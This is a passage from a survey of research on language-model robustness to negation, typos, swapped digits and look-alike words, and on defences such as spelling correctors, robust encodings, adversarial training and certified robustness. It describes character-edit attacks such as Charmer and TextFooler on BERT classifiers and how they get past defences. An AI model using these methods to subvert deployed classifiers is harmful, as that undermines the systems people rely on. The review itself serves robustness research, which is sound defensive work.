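| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

These figures complicate the argument about look-alike words, which depends on a stray "not" sharply changing the model's answer. If a model often overlooks "not", a stray one will sometimes leave its answer unchanged, but the model will also overlook a "not" that the writer intended.

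Some of these repeated answers may be reasonable. Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", which is one letter away from "What is now the capital of Spain?" A user who typed the first question might well have wanted the answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but those checks don't show that anyone would ask them.

Models repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident in them. The researchers' measurements suggest that the model processes "not" as a negation but gives it too little weight, although this pattern would also fit a model that treats "not" as a slip. When a model did change its answer, the negation shifted the hidden state of the prompt's last token in much the same direction whatever the question was. The shift weakened the original answer and strengthened another of the same type,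 such as "Paris". When the researchers subtracted the shift in Gemma 3 12B, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of cases. They conclude that models repeat a strongly supported answer when the negation weakens it too little to change the output.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". It also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

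### Confusable words in science questions

People often type "there" for "their" or "to" for "too", and readers usually understand what they mean. Tran tested such substitutions on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, changing the questions but not the answer options. Average accuracy fell by only 0.85 percentage points, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

A fall of 0.85 points is about ten fewer correct answers. If all fifty changed answers moved between right and wrong, roughly thirty went from right to wrong and twenty from wrong to right. Fifty answers are about 4% of the total, but the share of edited questions whose answers changed may be higher, since some questions probably contain no confusable word.

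In one example, "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" became "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" The model's answer changed from wind, which is correct, to snow. Both versions had the same number of tokens, so the edit did not split a word into pieces.

This edit is close to the kind that attacks based on importance scores are supposed to miss. A ranked attack would probably try "of" last because it is a minor word, and many attacks exclude it altogether. The added letter also leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the edited question is an adversarial example in the strict sense. The model answered "snow", which is a form of precipitation, as if "NOT" were missing from the question.

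One example can't show why the answer changed. Tran chose it from the answers that had gone wrong and does not report how confident the model was before the edit. If the model found wind and snow almost equally likely, any small change to the text might have switched its answer. Doubled spaces also changed some answers in the same tests.

The small changes in average accuracy that Mibayashi and Ohshima and Zhu and colleagues found with homophones may hide similar shifts in individual answers.

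### Numbers with swapped digits

Zhu and colleagues also examined which typos most often led to wrong answers in GSM8K, the set of maths problems. In 237 cases, a model that had solved a problem received it again with two adjacent characters swapped in 10% of the words. When a swap affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when no number was affected.

The researchers then ran a regression that also included the share of corrupted tokens and the attention those tokens received. Only corrupting a number clearly predicted a wrong answer. They explain that a number usually appears only once in a problem and can't be inferred from the rest of the text.

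Swapping two digits can create a different problem, which complicates this finding. Suppose a baker has 48 rolls and sells 12, leaving 36. If a typo turns 48 into 84, the correct answer becomes 72. A model that answers 72, as a person would, has made no mistake in reading or arithmetic, but it is marked wrong because the answer key still lists 36.

Zhu and colleagues note, when discussing repairs, that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that no program can recover the original from the edited text. But they define their typos as changes that preserve the intended meaning, and they score every answer against the original problem without recalculating the correct answer. The 77% therefore combines real errors with correct answers to a changed problem, in unknown proportions. The paper's list of limitations doesn't mention this.

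Their other results suggest that correct answers to changed problems could be a large part of it. On the three benchmarks without maths problems, swapped characters always did less harm to OpenAI's models than wrong-key typos. On GSM8K, they did much more:

| Model | Points lost on GSM8K, wrong key | Points lost on GSM8K, swapped characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 4 | 15 |
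| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 9 | 23 |

Swapped digits would produce this pattern. A strong model can recover most misspelled words, but it can't recover 48 after the digits have been swapped to make 84. The pattern doesn't prove that swapped digits are the cause, because wrong-key typos might also change digits, and the researchers don't report how often either kind of typo did.

The 33% is better evidence that misspelled words themselves do harm, since no number had changed in those problems. The main doubt is whether the count of affected numbers includes numbers written as words, such as "three", which becomes "there" when two letters are swapped.

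The same problem affects the researchers' comparison of typos in relevant and irrelevant sentences. The relevant sentences contain the numbers needed for the answer, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the problem as changed by the typos. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that a word's importance predicts how much harm an ordinary misspelling does.

The researchers could settle the question by working out the new answer to each problem with a changed number and counting how often models gave it. Zhao and colleagues avoided this issue by leaving numbers unchanged.

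### Models that correct text without saying so

A model may also return a familiar word when the task requires an unusual string. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, asked four small or older models to delete, insert or replace letters in 1,000 common English words. In some cases the model returned "include" or "chat" when the right output was "iclude" or "chac". The researchers call this auto-correction but do not report how often it happened.

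In each of their examples, the model outputs the word it started with. It may therefore have failed to make the edit, rather than making it and then correcting the result.

As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues propose having the model spell the word out as separate letters, edit the letters, and then join them. In one test, accuracy was 99.3% at the first step, 89.6% at the second and 63.6% at the third. Most of the errors came when the model had to write the edited letters as a single string, which was usually not a word. This is where auto-correction would cause errors, though unfamiliar strings may also be hard to write for other reasons.

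Copying text from images is a more direct test because the correct output is what is on the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on documents with altered words. Scrambled words added 2.04 percentage points to the word error rate of a small Qwen model. Telling the model to copy everything exactly and not to fix any words reduced the increase to 1.07 points.

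Explicitly telling the model not to correct the text raised its error rate on unaltered documents from 0.29% to 0.66%. If the added errors are counted on top of those rates, the total error rate for scrambled documents fell only from 2.33% to 1.73%.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, found that vision-language models corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and left others. DocTR, a conventional text-recognition program, did not appear to correct spelling, but it misread some characters.

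Silent correction is useful when a reader wants the intended message, but harmful when the exact wording matters, as in a contract or a historical record. These studies show that models sometimes correct misspellings without being asked, but none measured how often models replace one valid word with another. They therefore don't show whether a model would change a mistaken "not" back to "now", or wrongly change a correct "not".

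### How common the dangerous neighbours are

No published study seems to measure how often minor words are one letter away from a word that would reverse the sentence's meaning. Such a study would need to list the one-letter neighbours of common minor words, count how often people type them by mistake, and check how each changes real sentences. Without those figures, nobody can say how often slips like "not" for "now" cause errors.

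The nearest estimates cover all real-word errors, without separating harmless ones from those that reverse the meaning. *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024) cites a finding that at least 16% of single-edit errors can produce a real word. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies with a higher figure, 25% to 40% of spelling errors.

Research on speech recognition offers some evidence of how often a wrong word goes unnoticed. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) examined cases in which a transcription program replaced one word with another, such as "accent" with "absent". The substitution lost the original meaning in 88.5% of cases, and the wrong word made sense in context in 50.6%. At least 39.1% of the substitutions must therefore have lost the original meaning while still making sense.

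Typing slips may be less deceptive than speech recognition errors, because a recogniser tends to choose words that fit the sentence, while typing slips occur regardless of fit. Also, most changes of meaning are not reversals. But the overlap shows that context often fails to reveal a wrong word, so a model that relies on context to detect slips would miss many of them.

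## Trials of spelling correction, robust training and certification

Spelling checkers are often suggested as a way to remove typos before the model reads the text, but they would need to catch every typo and always restore the right word. A checker that relies on a word list can't catch "not" typed for "now", because both words are on the list. It may also replace an obvious misspelling with the wrong word.

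### How often a checker restores the right word

Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, gave distorted words without context to five people, several language models and GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker. The distortions were typos, respellings based on sound, and look-alike characters. The table shows how often each restored the original word.

| | Typos | Respelling by sound | Look-alike characters |
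|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Aspell | 47.2% | 65.8% | 37.9% |
| People | 56.9% | 72.3% | 63.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.7% | 56.6% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 | 66.2% | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Aspell restored fewer than half of the words with typos. Many of the distortions were heavier than ordinary slips, so Aspell would probably do better on everyday text. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did better than people on typos, and newer models may do better still. Even when they saw the surrounding paragraph, the weaker models Llama 2 and Mistral restored fewer than half of the words they had missed without it.

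The test left out words shorter than four letters, which are often the hardest to restore. For example, "niw" is one letter away from "now", "new" and "nil", so its spelling doesn't show which word the writer meant.

### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues proposed a more specialised corrector to protect classifiers from typos. Their corrector, a small neural network, reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The classifier then receives the predicted words instead of the original text.

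The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" therefore give it the same input, so swapping inner letters can't cause harm. "Form" and "from" also give it the same input, so the network can distinguish them only by the rest of the sentence.

The researchers trained a word-recognition network on film reviews with added typos. Its vocabulary was 10,000 words, and they tried three ways of handling any word it did not recognise: leaving the word unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or passing it to a second recogniser trained on more text. They compared these with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker that uses context, and with two ways of retraining BERT. One added random typos to the training data, and the other, called adversarial training, added edits that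 had caused the model to make errors.

| Defence | Words wrong after correction | Accuracy, no edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
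| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version of the corrector that restored the most words was not the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They made every permitted edit to one word in a sentence and counted how many different texts reached the classifier after correction. Leaving unknown words unchanged produced 30.3 different texts per 100 edits, while replacing them with "a" produced 11.3. An attacker who can try every edit benefits from more texts to choose from, even if most of the corrections are right.

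In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, however, replacing unknown words lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names.

The edits hardly affected human readers. In a check of 50 reviews that BERT had misclassified after an edit, 48 still expressed the original sentiment. But neither the attack nor the typos used to train the recogniser changed a word's first or last letter, so the recogniser was never trained to correct "not" to "now".

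### One code for a word and its misspellings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tried to leave an attacker almost no way to change what the classifier receives. They built a fixed table that assigns a code to each of 100,000 common words and gives a misspelling the same code as the word it probably came from. The classifier receives only the codes.

Words that share a misspelling make this difficult. "Aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt". If the two words have different codes, some typos will receive the wrong one, but if they share a code, the classifier can't tell them apart. Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability (a word and its typos get the same code) and fidelity (different words remain distinguishable).

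The simplest table gives the same code to all words linked by shared misspellings, even through a chain of other words. "At" and "about" therefore get the same code, although they share no misspelling. A second table groups words only when the gain in stability outweighs the loss of distinctions between common words.

The attack in their tests could put one typo in every word, provided the first and last letters stayed the same. An average film-review sentence has about 10^97 such versions. The table reduces them to so few sequences of codes that the researchers could usually check them all. For 66% of the film-review sentences, every version produced the same sequence. These are the average accuracies over six classification tasks:

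| System | No typos | Worst typos found |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the 2019 word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with the second table of codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% is a guaranteed minimum for this kind of attack, whereas the other two figures in the last column come from a limited search, and a better search could produce lower ones. Getting the guarantee reduces accuracy on correctly spelled text by about ten points.

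Two words can share a misspelling under these rules only if they have the same first and last letters, so "now" may share a code with "new" but never with "not". "Form" and "from" share a code in the simplest table. Typing one for the other by mistake therefore doesn't affect the classifier, but the classifier also can't distinguish them when the writer chose the right word.

### Charmer against both defences

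Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the recogniser and the codes with Charmer, their attack that searches for places where an edit does harm. They first applied the five rules from their test on undefended BERT, then lifted one at a time. The table lists the rules and gives Charmer's success rate on film reviews.

| Rule lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
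| No word edited twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No words under four letters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Last letter fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First letter fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lower-case letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The robust encodings stopped almost every attack under the five rules but almost none once Charmer could use other characters. A likely reason is that the table of codes maps any string that is not a permitted misspelling of a listed word to a mask token, so putting a "$" inside a word probably hides it from the model. Hiding a few words can change the label of a short review.

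Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that such defences give a false sense of security. Their conclusion is fair for deliberate attacks, but people rarely type a "$" in the middle of a word by accident. They do mistype first and last letters, as in "teh" for "the", so the results for those rules are more worrying for everyday use.

### Why lifting the short-word rule shows little

The rule about short words protects both "now" and "not", so lifting it might show whether attacks miss harmful edits to minor words. Doing so raised attack success against the recogniser by only about four points and did not change success against the encodings.

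However, the first and last letters were still fixed, and a three-letter word has only one letter between them. In lower-case letters, "now" has 179 different one-character edits, and only 77 of them keep the initial n and final w. Those 77 include "new" but exclude "not", "how", "low", "nor", "know" and "snow", so the edit central to the argument was never allowed.

Another reason the encodings were unaffected is that Jones and colleagues allowed edits to short words, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the short-word rule to both earlier studies. One example from Jones and colleagues turns "the" into "thae" and "was" into "wis". Lifting the rule therefore mostly added edits that the table of codes already covered.

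The four-point rise against the recogniser may not come from edits to minor words either. Film reviews contain short words that express the opinion, such as "bad" and "fun", and an importance score would rank those highly. A useful test would remove the short-word and last-letter rules together, still allow only lower-case letters, and record which words the successful edits changed. It would also need new labels for reviews whose meaning the edits reversed.

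### Training on edited text

Another defence is to train the classifier on attacked text instead of correcting its input. Pruthi and colleagues found that this barely helped and that the training did not carry over to new words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success by generating edits throughout training. They trained BERT to classify film reviews correctly and to give similar outputs for the original and edited versions.

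The researchers trained some models on one-character edits from Charmer and others on word substitutions from TextGrad. They then attacked the models with one Charmer edit or TextFooler's synonym swaps.

| Training | Accuracy, no edits | Character attack succeeds | Synonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| On character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
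| On word substitutions | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits cut the success of character attacks by more than two-thirds but left synonym attacks just as effective. Training on word substitutions reduced the success of synonym attacks but not of character attacks. The researchers write that this training made character attacks more effective, but the 3.3-point rise is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs (4.9 points).

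If both attacks exploited the same weakness, training against one should have helped at least a little against the other. The results therefore suggest that learning to cope with misspelled words is largely separate from learning to cope with substituted ones. This evidence is limited because the character attack could make only one edit, while TextFooler could replace many words, so a small improvement against synonyms might not have been enough to stop it.

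The human ratings showed that TextGrad's substitutions often change the sentiment, but the training still pushes the model towards its original answer, which may then be the wrong label. This may be one reason accuracy on unedited reviews fell by over 11 points. Character edits cause the same problem when they produce a word that reverses the meaning.

### Repairing prompts for language models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a repair step helps newer language models answer misspelled questions. They used 100 yes/no questions about passages and 100 maths problems, with typos in 10% of the words, to test Llama 3.1 8B. They tried a spelling checker, an instruction warning the model of possible errors, and asking the model to rewrite the prompt before answering.

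They report results as shares of the lost accuracy. Converted back into percentages of correct answers, they are:

| Repair | Yes/no, wrong key | Yes/no, swapped letters | Maths, wrong key | Maths, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 83% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Typos, no repair | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spelling checker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Instruction about errors | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
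| Model rewrites the prompt | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |

The spelling checker changed each score by no more than four questions, which could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues say it did worse with swapped letters because it often chose a real but incorrect word.

Rewriting the prompt recovered half of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on maths problems, but it sharply reduced accuracy on the yes/no questions. The researchers attribute this to the model changing parts of the passage that the question depended on. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because guessing would have done better, getting about half of the yes/no questions right. Many responses probably contained no usable answer.

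Rewriting with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was safer but not reliable. It raised accuracy on yes/no questions with wrong-key typos from 72% to 80%, roughly the accuracy on clean text, but made no difference in the other three conditions.

### When a correction creates a real-word error

Zhu and colleagues then built a repair tool that first flags words that are rare, unexpected in context or split into unusually many tokens. This detection step scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

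For each flagged word, the tool chooses the most frequent known word within two edits. This restored the right word in 67% of cases. A more cautious version, limited to one edit, restored it in 70%. Neither version clearly improved accuracy for any of the four models on either task, and in one case accuracy clearly fell.

Such a rule can miscorrect the committee sentence. If the sentence contains "niw", the most frequent English word within two edits is probably "in", which gives "The committee has in approved the drug". With a limit of one edit, the main candidates are "now" and "new", and the rule picks whichever is more common in the word list.

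A wrong correction is itself a real-word error. Zhu and colleagues argue that it does more harm than the original fragments, because a familiar word hides the mistake that fragments would reveal. This could explain why restoring two-thirds of the words did not help. But they did not measure the effects of right and wrong corrections separately, and their maths problems also contained altered numbers, which the tool could not repair.

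They also gave the models the original tokens, which restored accuracy completely. They take this as evidence that the damage is in the input, not in the model's reasoning. But the result was inevitable, because a model given the original tokens is answering the original question.

### How a classifier can guarantee its answer

A defence that works against today's attacks may fail against a better one. Certification avoids this by proving that no permitted edit can change a classifier's answer to a particular text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) does this by deleting words at random and taking a vote among the classifier's answers.

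One system makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes each word from each copy with probability p. A classifier trained on texts with words deleted in this way labels every copy, and the system outputs the most common label.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. The chance that a copy has lost all of them is p^r, and such a copy gives no sign of the attack. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. If a is the winning label's share of the votes and b is the runner-up's, the worst case takes that share from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. The answer is safe if

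a − b ≥ 2(1 − p^r)

The same limit covers insertions and deletions. The largest r that satisfies it is the certified radius. For example, if p is 0.9 and the vote is 80% to 20%, the lead is 0.6. Three edits can reduce that lead by at most 0.54, but four could reduce it by up to 0.69, so the certified radius is 3. Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius can't exceed 6 at this deletion rate.

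In practice, the system estimates the votes from a sample, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. These are the results for five kinds of text:

| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without voting | With voting | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
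| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

The radius counts edits to whole words. A typo inside a word counts as one edit, and a typo that adds or removes a space counts as two. A radius of 2 therefore covers any single-character typo or any two synonym swaps.

Voting also made the classifier more robust to both kinds of attack. In news topic classification with 90% of words deleted, it raised accuracy under TextFooler's synonym swaps from 22.1% to 56.1%, and under DeepWordBug's typos from 43.5% to 56.9%. Classifiers that learn to work with most words missing can't rely heavily on any single word, so it matters less whether an attacker misspells or replaces one.

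*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves the method by varying the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts can lose more words and remain recognisable. This raised the median number of edited texts that a guarantee covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. On long articles, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so by the figures in *CERT-ED*, that increase would correspond to only four or five more edited words.

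### Guarantees for individual characters

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe a stricter method that guarantees robustness to character edits without random sampling. They calculate the most that one edit can change a classifier's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. They train the classifier so that this change never exceeds 1. If a text has a margin of 2.3, any two edits will then leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

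The method needs only one run of the classifier, but its guarantees cover few texts. The best model for news topics classified 74.80% of clean texts correctly. Its answer was guaranteed to stay correct for 38.80% of texts after any one edit and for 13.93% after any two. Testing every possible one-edit change showed that the answer stayed correct for 62.07% of texts, so the method failed to guarantee over a third of the texts that were safe from one edit.

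Short texts were harder to certify, and the authors suggest this is because changing one character is likely to affect the meaning less in a longer text. The method works only for small convolutional networks that read characters. The authors say tokenizers are one of the obstacles to extending it to current language models.

### When the answer should change

Under all these guarantees, the model's answer stays the same after any permitted edit, even one that changes the correct answer. In the committee example, if a certificate covers one edit, the model must keep answering "yes" when "now" becomes "not". A model that answers both versions correctly can't have a certificate for either.

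The deletions that give the voting method its guarantee can also remove the information that the answer depends on. With a 90% deletion rate, "not" and "approved" both survive in only one copy in a hundred, so the negation has almost no effect on the vote. Huang and colleagues suggest that the presence or absence of single words such as "not" may explain why their method lost the most accuracy on film reviews. They also acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning in some tasks.

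The guarantee makes more sense for spam or news topics, where one word should rarely decide the answer. A writer who typed "not" by mistake for "now" would also want it. But the certificate depends only on the size of the edit, so it covers the slip and the deliberate negation alike.

For a single edit, researchers could avoid the problem by checking every variant, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did to find the 62.07%. Few variants of the committee sentence contain a different ordinary word, so a person could label those by hand. The model would then pass only if it kept its answer for "niw" and changed it for "not".
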